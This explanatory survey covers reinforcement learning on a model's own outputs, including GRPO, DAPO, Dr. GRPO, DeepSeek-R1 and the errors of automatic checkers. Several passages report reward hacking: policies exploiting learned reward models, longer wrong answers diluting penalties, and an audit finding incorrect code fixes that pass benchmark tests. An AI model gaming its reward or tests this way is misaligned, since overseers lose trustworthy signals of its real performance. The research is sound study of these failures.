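# Training Language Models on Their Own Outputs: Verifiable Rewards, Multi-Turn Objectives, Personalisation Costs and Risks

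## How a model is trained on its own outputs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text, mostly written by people, and then adjust it in further stages, together called post-training, until it answers questions, follows instructions and writes working code. For some years, post-training also relied on people. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to copy, or read two of its answers and marked the better one. In a newer approach, the model writes its own training text. It makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check identifies the successful ones, and training then makes attempts like those more likely.

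### Tokens, sampling and the policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling. At a low setting of a parameter called temperature, the software nearly always draws the most likely token, while a higher setting gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and training a model on its own outputs depends on this variation.

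The probability of a complete output y in reply to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model writes that three-token output 36% of the time. To make an output more likely, training has to raise the probabilities of its tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the model is the policy. A rollout is one complete output that the policy produces during training, including any calls to tools such as a calculator.

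### Once round the loop

A weak model asked "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" will sometimes add before it multiplies and answer 21 instead of the correct 11.

The loop begins when the model generates a set of rollouts. Suppose it samples eight, of which three multiply first and reach 11, four reach 21, and one miscalculates 2 × 3 and reaches 10. A small program, called the verifier or checker, then compares the final number in each rollout with the stored answer, ignoring the working. Three rollouts pass and five fail. The selection step keeps the three that pass and discards the rest. The update step then changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that each token in the three remaining rollouts becomes slightly more probable after the tokens before it. Some update rules also use the failures. For example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which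 DeepSeek used for its R1 model, makes the failed rollouts less probable.

In the next round, perhaps five of the eight rollouts reach 11. That one answer is not useful in itself, but the three rollouts kept from the previous round all began by multiplying. When the same thing happens across thousands of different sums, the model learns the order of operations.

### Where the gain comes from

A model can't learn anything new from its own writing alone. Suppose the developers skip the check and train on all eight rollouts. The model produces each answer about as often as its own probabilities predict, so the training text already matches the model, and on average the update changes nothing. Any change comes from chance variation in the small sample. Over many rounds, these random changes can add up to model collapse, the gradual loss of rare content and of quality.

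With the check in place, the training text no longer matches the model. Correct answers made up three eighths of what the model wrote and make up all of what it trains on. The difference came from outside, from the stored answer 11. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, put this in a formula. If r(x, y) is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the surviving text follows the distribution

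q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) × p(y | x),

which is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers struck out. The update then moves the model towards q.

Training this way has two limits. First, a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, even for a rollout of ten thousand tokens. Second, selection can only pick from what the model writes. If the model solves a problem one time in a thousand, more than 99% of batches of eight attempts will contain no correct answer to keep. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran into this second limit with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and could not get the loop started even on addition.

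Within those limits, a model can learn more from its own text than from human text. Singh and colleagues trained two copies of a model on about 5,000 competition maths questions, one with a human-written solution to each question and the other with a single correct solution that the model had written. The second copy scored higher on new problems. The researchers guess that a model's own solutions are closer to what it would naturally produce, and so are easier to learn from.

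### Who wrote the text, and how often feedback comes

Most of the relevant training methods can be classified by the source of the text the model trains on and by whether feedback comes once per output or at every token.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. These are usually written by people or another model, so the training is off-policy, meaning that the text does not come from the current model. Feedback is dense because every token in the example is a target. Reinforcement learning is on-policy because it trains the model on rollouts it has just sampled. When a checker provides the feedback, it is sparse, with one result for the whole output.

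*On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training and reinforcement learning to ways of learning chess. Off-policy training is like watching a grandmaster. The moves are superb, but they come in positions that a novice seldom reaches. Similarly, a model that makes an early mistake its examples never contained can drift further and further from anything it has practised. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach. The learner plays its own games, but the only feedback is who won. A model that answers 21 to a maths problem learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic.

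Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the teacher generates the text, and the student learns to reproduce either the teacher's tokens or its full set of probabilities at each step. In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it generated itself, and the teacher scores every token.

| Method | Who wrote the text | How often feedback comes |
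|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model (off-policy) | At every token |
| Ordinary distillation | The teacher (off-policy) | At every token |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | The current model (on-policy) | Once per output |
| On-policy distillation | The current model (on-policy) | At every token |

The distinction between on-policy and off-policy training is less sharp than it appears in the table. Singh and colleagues sampled a large batch of solutions from one fixed version of their model, filtered the batch, and then trained on it. The model was learning from its own text, but by the end of training that text came from an outdated version. Standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the newest version, so the text stays current, but this takes more compute with a large model.

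### KL divergence

Reinforcement learning and distillation both need a measure of how far one model's behaviour is from another's, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each output sampled from the first model has a probability under both models. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

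Suppose that before training a model answers the sum above with 11 half the time and 21 half the time, and that after training it says 11 nine times in ten. The divergence of the trained model from the original is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

If the model is trained further, until 99 in 100 of its answers are correct, the divergence rises to 0.92 bits. Divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because it depends on the direction of measurement. From the original model to the one that is right nine times in ten, it is 0.74 bits. Reinforcement learning mostly uses the divergence to limit how far the model drifts from where it started. The training objective subtracts a penalty that grows with this drift, which helps the model keep its other skills as it learns to increase its reward. Distillation instead minimises the divergence between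 a student model and a teacher model. On-policy distillation measures it from the student to the teacher, while ordinary distillation, where the teacher writes the text, measures it from the teacher to the student.

### What "verifiable" means

The older way to reward a model's own outputs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The model being trained (the policy) then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This suits requests with no single right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

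A task is verifiable when a program can decide by a fixed rule whether an output succeeded. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where a grader must weigh clarity and completeness, with a request for the sum of all primes below 20, where the grader only has to check for 77. A verifiable task can have more than one correct answer. For example, many different programs compute Fibonacci numbers, and a few tests on known values can check any of them. The researchers who named the method therefore dropped their first idea, "RL with Ground Truth rewards", for a term that also covers tests and rules.

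A reward model trained on human ratings estimates an opinion, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find outputs that it overrates. A checker doesn't estimate an opinion, but it can still pass a wrong output or fail a right one, and a correct final number can follow nonsensical working. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement and ranks the signals they rely on, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. The improvements that researchers have demonstrated tend to be stronger for signals higher in the ranking.

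### From STaR to RLVR

Lambert remarks that updating a system according to whether its answer was right is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues built an early version for models that reason in words, called STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and gave it a few worked examples and thousands of questions that had answers but no worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to write the next batch.

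Questions the model got wrong produced no training text, so progress stalled. To get round this, STaR showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then removed the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger and 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct training. The filter also let through bad reasoning, because CommonsenseQA questions have five options and a guess is right a fifth of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it.

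In 2023, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind scaled up the sampling, using Google's PaLM 2 models to generate 32 solutions to each maths problem and 64 to each programming problem. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data, and repeated the process for a few rounds. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose by about six percentage points. The larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions, which is weak evidence that sampling new solutions from the improved model helps. In programming, the first round brought most of the gain, and the second lowered test scores even though training scores kept rising. The researchers suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 programming problems.

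Zelikman and colleagues found that hints helped and that sampling at a higher temperature let in too many correct answers with bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues found instead that sampling worked and hints let in bad reasoning. The strength of the models may explain some of this difference, since lucky guesses should make up a smaller share of a strong model's correct answers. Later researchers have also disagreed about whether to retrain from the original model each round or continue from the last one, as *AdaSTaR* (2025) notes. In the DeepMind experiments, both choices did about equally well on the programming benchmark that supplied the training problems, but retraining from the original model did better on a different one.

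The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) dates from November 2024. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, took the standard RLHF objective and put a checking function where the reward model had been. Training maximises the average of

v(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where v is 10 for a correct output and 0 for any other, and β sets how tight the leash is. About 30,000 prompts supplied the practice, half of them maths problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. In the largest model this last stage of training raised the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3, while the average over ten benchmarks moved only from 79.6 to 80.7. A looser leash usually lowered the average.

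Lambert and colleagues themselves called RLVR a simplified form of methods like STaR. The bigger change around that time was in scale. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed how far this kind of training could improve a capable model, and the rest of the industry adopted it.

Cost is a major reason to train models on their own outputs, because expert-written solutions are expensive. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that ratings may stop being informative once a model is about as good as the people who rate it. Ordinary fine-tuning goes over its examples once or twice, according to Lambert, whereas RLVR, which scores answers with a checker, may revisit the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, with new attempts each time. This shifts spending from labour to computing.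 For the smallest Tülu 3 model, preference training took 10 hours on eight graphics processors and the RLVR stage took 65. Singh and colleagues note that for any new task, people still have to collect the problems and supply a way to score the answers.

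## From a pass or fail to a change in the model

A checker returns one number per rollout, which doesn't show which of the model's parameters to change. Turning that number into a parameter update takes an objective and a little calculus. RLVR usually uses the objective from Tülu 3, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, though a pass normally earns 1 instead of 10. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training.

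A checker has no slope to follow, because a tiny change to one parameter does not make a wrong answer slightly less wrong. The model's probabilities, however, do change smoothly with its parameters. For any rollout y, calculus gives the direction s(y) in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability of y fastest. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, start from a standard identity that uses these directions:

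slope of the average reward = average of (r(y) − b) × s(y).

A rollout whose reward r is above the baseline b moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more likely, and one whose reward is below b moves them in the opposite direction. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the rollout. It leaves the average movement unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one and cannot all rise together, but a good choice makes the estimate from a small sample less noisy. If b is 0, failures have no effect, and the update amounts to fine-tuning on the correct rollouts, much as in STaR. If b is above 0, the update also moves the parameters away from failed rollouts.

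### GRPO and a worked example

Researchers call r − b the advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with a second network, the value model, which predicts from a half-written rollout how it will turn out. That network is usually about as large as the policy. Its task is also hard, as DeepSeek's developers point out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), because a long piece of reasoning may later contradict its own beginning. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

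advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight rollouts for a maths problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so each of the two successes gets a stronger push than each of the six failures gets in the other direction. A wrong answer that the checker wrongly marked correct would get the same +1.73. Every token in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage, so a sound step in a failed rollout becomes less likely along with the mistake.

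The size of the reward doesn't affect these numbers. If a pass earned 10 points, or a fail earned −1, the division would give the same advantages.

Developers usually take several update steps from one batch of rollouts, and after the first step the policy no longer matches the version that generated them. GRPO accounts for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It also clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a successful rollout is 20% more likely than it was under the old policy, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective.

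GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it takes less compute. DeepSeek found that PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO on the MATH benchmark, but came close after careful tuning.

### Problems that produce no update

If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. In both cases, only the KL penalty acts on the model.

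Bay and Yearick prove something more general for pass-or-fail rewards. When k of G rollouts are correct, the first GRPO update for that problem, leaving the KL penalty aside, is exactly

σ × (average s of the correct rollouts − average s of the wrong ones), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here σ is the group's standard deviation, the same number GRPO divides by. With eight rollouts, it is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.43 when two are, 0.33 when one is and 0 when none are. A model therefore gets its largest updates from problems it solves about half the time.

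If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, this is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, but 66% at a success rate of 5% or 95%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. About 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. With groups of 64, 17% would still produce none, partly because the model had solved 7% of the problems every time and 4% never.

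So whether a training problem is useful depends on the model being trained. As the model improves, it begins to always solve problems that it used to solve half the time, and the useful part of the dataset shrinks. Developers can filter problems by the model's current success rate, replace the ones it has mastered, or run more rollouts on the hard ones. Hard problems can need many more rollouts. Bay and Yearick calculate that on a problem with a 50% success rate, a group of 11 rollouts gets 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give. At a 5% success rate, it takes a group of 69.

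### DeepSeek-R1

Before making R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero at scale using little besides this update rule. Its developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers. At each step they sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions and applied GRPO with β at only 0.001. The 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts.

The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. A program judged accuracy by matching the final answer or running test cases. The developers left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they were hard to check. They also did not use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because they had found that policies come to exploit such models in long runs. Every 400 steps they replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so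 the KL penalty limited how fast the policy drifted more than how far it drifted in total.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human competitors. A majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. The rollouts grew steadily longer, and the model began to check and revise its work, although the reward covered only the final answer and the format. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

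The base model contributed a good deal to this. Its pretraining text included much mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's developers credit this exposure with enabling the base model to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the developers took thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. They then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. Next they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and general tasks, and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also used reward models for helpfulness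 and safety. They used those preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. R1's accuracy on AIME was 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's. On ArenaHard, where a model judges replies to users' requests, R1 scored 92.3, up from R1-Zero's 53.6. Nearly all of the mathematical skill had come from training against the checker, and most of the gain in general helpfulness came from the later stages.

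### What the variants change

Other developers had trouble reproducing the result. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reached with the same model. In *DAPO* (2025), the team traced the shortfall to several faults and fixed them one at a time.

The first fault was that the software cut off rollouts at the length limit and marked them as failures, even when the reasoning was sound. Ignoring these rollouts raised the score to 36%, and the team later added a penalty that grows as a rollout nears the limit.

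Clipping caused another problem. A token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before the clip took effect, but a token at 0.9 had a ceiling of 1.08, so it could rise all the way to 1. Likely tokens became near-certain while unlikely ones stayed unlikely, and the rollouts in some groups became almost identical. DAPO raises the clip's upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound unchanged. DeepSeek had used a far looser clip for R1 after finding that a tight one blocked the updates for many tokens.

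The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came when the team started discarding groups that all passed or all failed and kept sampling until each batch was full of mixed groups. The team added its changes in a fixed order, so the figures don't show what each would do alone. The finished system took half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. The team also left out the KL penalty, arguing that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway. But it tested only mathematics, and Tülu 3 had reported that a weaker KL penalty usually lowered a model's average score over a wider range of tasks.

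DAPO also changes how GRPO treats length, as does Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Plain GRPO first averages over the tokens within each rollout, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. Both variants remove this effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy stays flat.

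Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. The objection to dividing, as Lambert explains it, is that the advantages become large when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then small. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. But Bay and Yearick's formula shows that the update for the whole group is still smaller than for an even split. Dividing makes the update shrink more slowly as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. In their simulation with groups of eight, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

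Whether that is a fault depends on the goal. In the same simulation, GRPO averaged a success rate of 0.99 on the hardest quarter of the problems, while Dr. GRPO averaged 0.88. The simulated policy had one independent parameter for each problem and was not a language model, so the result illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show which method trains better models.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a distortion caused by learning only from mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. Rescaling by the standard deviation does not remove it. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, mixed groups of eight answers have an average success rate of about 15%. The problem therefore looks easier than it is, and a correct answer gets too little credit for how rare it is.

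*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of the same name to deal with correct solutions that a group happens to miss. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and one unusual correct method accounts for 5% of its attempts. By the paper's formula, the chance that a group produces an update but misses this method is 45% for a group of two, 66% for eight and 19% for 32. Each such update tends to make the common solutions more likely at the expense of the unusual one, so the usual group sizes are about the worst for keeping rare solutions. F-GRPO multiplies every advantage by (1 − share correct)^γ, with γ usually at 0.5, so that groups with many successes count for less.

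The table applies the three formulas to a group of eight. The updates are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | GRPO advantage, correct / wrong | Update size, GRPO | Update size, Dr. GRPO | Update size, F-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
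| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Dr. GRPO reduces the weight of both easy and hard problems, while F-GRPO mainly reduces the weight of easy ones. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight rollouts, F-GRPO raised average accuracy on maths benchmarks from 37.3% to 38.6%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, about what plain GRPO achieved with four times as many rollouts.

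### Partial credit

All these variants leave the reward unchanged. For a weak model on a hard task, an all-or-nothing reward may itself be the problem, since all the attempts in almost every group will fail.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026). They used GRPO to train the model to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that require linking several facts. One version of the reward gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 for anything else. A second gave partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Marie Skłodowska Curie" earns 0.8, but the wrong answer "Pierre Curie" still earns 0.5. The third version was the same as the second, except that a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1.

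The researchers trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested the models on seven sets of questions, six of which were not used in training. Before training, the model's answers exactly matched the reference answer 9.2% of the time. After up to 180 training steps, the average exact-match rate was 27.1% with the exact-match reward, 30.5% with partial credit and 30.7% with partial credit plus the format rule. With every seed, the model trained with the exact-match reward scored lowest, even though that reward is based on the same measure.

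The likely explanation is that many groups produced no update. Early in training, fewer than 5% of rollouts matched exactly. At that rate, more than three quarters of groups of five would contain no match, while partial credit would still give many of the wrong answers different scores. The researchers did not record how often every answer in a group received the same reward, so they offer this as a hypothesis. It fits their finding that the exact-match runs had the smallest updates. The exact-match models also left 22.8% of their attempts at multi-step questions unfinished, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the other two. Among attempts that finished after the most productive number of searches, the exact-match models were at least as accurate as the others.

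The evidence is thin in places. The exact-match version came last all three times, but there was a 1 in 27 chance of that even if the type of reward made no difference. One exact-match run that continued to 310 steps recovered to 31.8%, so the exact-match reward may only be slow to start working. Jayadas and colleagues also cite an experiment with larger models (three billion parameters or more) in which partial credit did worse because the models stopped giving final answers. Partial credit can also inflate the training reward. In the longest set of runs, the version with the format rule had the highest reward during training but the lowest rate of exact matches. A full run cost only $120 to $140 in rented computing, so a developer can afford to try several rewards on a model this small.

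### Calibration rewards

A pass-or-fail reward gives the same zero to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 on average, so guessing always pays. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe a remedy from 2025 called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

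reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it reaches p². An answer that is right 30% of the time earns 0.09 on average with a stated confidence of 0.3, but −0.4 with a stated confidence of 1. Since p² grows with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. RLCR penalises overstated confidence but does not favour staying silent, because even an unlikely answer earns a small positive reward on average at the right confidence. It also gives GRPO differences in reward to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong, as long as the stated confidences differ.

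Adding the confidence term does not seem to lower accuracy much. In Puri and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 50% to 55% on a medical diagnosis dataset, but fell from 19% to 17% on questions with missing information and from 29% to 27% on programming tasks.

The same researchers extended the method to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. On the diagnosis dataset, where more than one condition can be a valid answer, they compared three diagnoses from a single response with three separate responses from the ordinary RLCR model. The single response contained more correct diagnoses on average, 0.77 against 0.65, and used less than half the tokens. But its first diagnosis was right less often, 43% of the time against 55%.

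## Automatic checkers and what their errors do to training

The update rule treats every verdict from the checker as correct, so it reinforces wrong answers that the checker accepts (false positives) and discourages correct answers that it rejects (false negatives). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce an error.

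### Answer comparison

In mathematics, programs that compare a final answer with a stored one seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one written in an unexpected form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs of this kind on answers from a reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. That share fell to 78% on a harder maths dataset and below 60% on general science questions. The programs also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

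Automatic checkers can reject correct answers because of how they are formatted. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote about 5,000 reference answers without changing their meaning and tested them on four checkers. The most tolerant checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the least tolerant 53.8%. Two settings of the same program disagreed on half of the rewrites, and in one of those settings whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Real models don't write all these variants equally often, so the figures are not error rates for training. They do show that a published maths score depends partly on checker settings that few papers report.

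One of Xin's four checkers also accepted wrong answers, because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. Its false-positive rate on off-by-one answers averaged 16%, but it rejected all of them when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more.

The stored answer can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, contain errors.

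### Unit tests and proof checkers

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They miss bugs that appear only on other inputs, so they tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by as much as 19% to 29%.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. An automated attacker found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks when it could try repeatedly, and for 18.4% in a single attempt. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the share was at least 25%. These figures measure how many tasks have a hole that a determined search can find, not how often an ordinary model passes with a bad fix. Adding tests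 can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct fix.

Even proof checkers don't prevent every error. Lean, a language for formal mathematics, has a small core program that checks every step of a proof, so persuasive wording can't get an invalid proof accepted. But the core checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five sets of Lean problems. Its software flagged 4,833 possible defects and mechanically proved 398 of them, including statements with counterexamples and statements that hold trivially. Some defects made a model's score too high and others made it too low.

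### Judging models and rubrics

When a program can't check an answer, developers often use a second language model as the judge. These judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH benchmark, Gupta and Joshi report that a judging model had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based program. Judges also accept some replies that have no content. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-70B accepted such replies 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. All three are older models, and larger models were not reliably better at rejecting these replies.

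There are exceptions to the pattern. One learned reward model for maths accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Judging models do better when they have less to judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for agents that handle email, calendars and other phone apps. The checker compares fixed fields such as identifiers exactly and uses a judging model only for free text. On 450 runs labelled by people, 99% of the runs it passed were real successes, and it recognised 95% of all successes. The corresponding figures for a judging model alone were 53% and 83%.

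For open-ended questions, such as medical advice, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, wrongly marked 10.3% of all medical criteria as met and 6.8% as not met. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, a more expensive judge, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields.

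### J, the strength of the signal

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, of which 3,000 are correct, and the checker has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. The checker accepts 2,700 of the correct answers and 350 of the 7,000 wrong ones. About 11.5% of the 3,050 answers that training reinforces are wrong, although the false-positive rate is only 5%.

Under this checker a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.05. The difference is

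J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85.

If a checker gives correct answers an average reward 0.85 higher than incorrect ones, the average update is 85% as large as with a perfect checker, where the difference would be 1, and points in the same direction. Only this difference matters because the update depends on how far each reward is from the baseline. The 85% figure applies before any division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

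This works because the errors are random. A wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing whatever it contains, so the model has no particular style of wrong answer to imitate, and over many rollouts the mistaken updates largely cancel. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of such errors in a simplified model of GRPO. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. The value of J then affects how fast the model learns but not how well it eventually performs, provided that training runs long enough and has no KL penalty. If J is zero, as with a checker that accepts everything, the model drifts without learning, and if J is below zero, it gets worse.

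Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the slowdown depends on the difficulty of the problem, and on hard problems false positives slow training far more than false negatives do. In the example, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers still shrinks to about 85% of its clean size. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers are correct, however, the same checker accepts 90 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, and by Rad and colleagues' formula the gap shrinks to 36%. A checker with the same J whose errors were all false negatives would keep the gap at 92%.

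Gupta and Joshi's experiments support this. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipped rewards at random. With J at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% when no rewards were flipped. So within a fixed training budget, slower learning also meant a lower final score.

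### Experiments with random flips

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 simple programming problems and measured the average share of unit tests it passed on 90 others. Training without added errors raised the score from 0.49 to 0.89. In the noisy runs, each group of rollouts had a set chance of having all its verdicts reversed. At rates up to 20%, the score stayed within one percentage point of the runs without added errors. It was about two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%.

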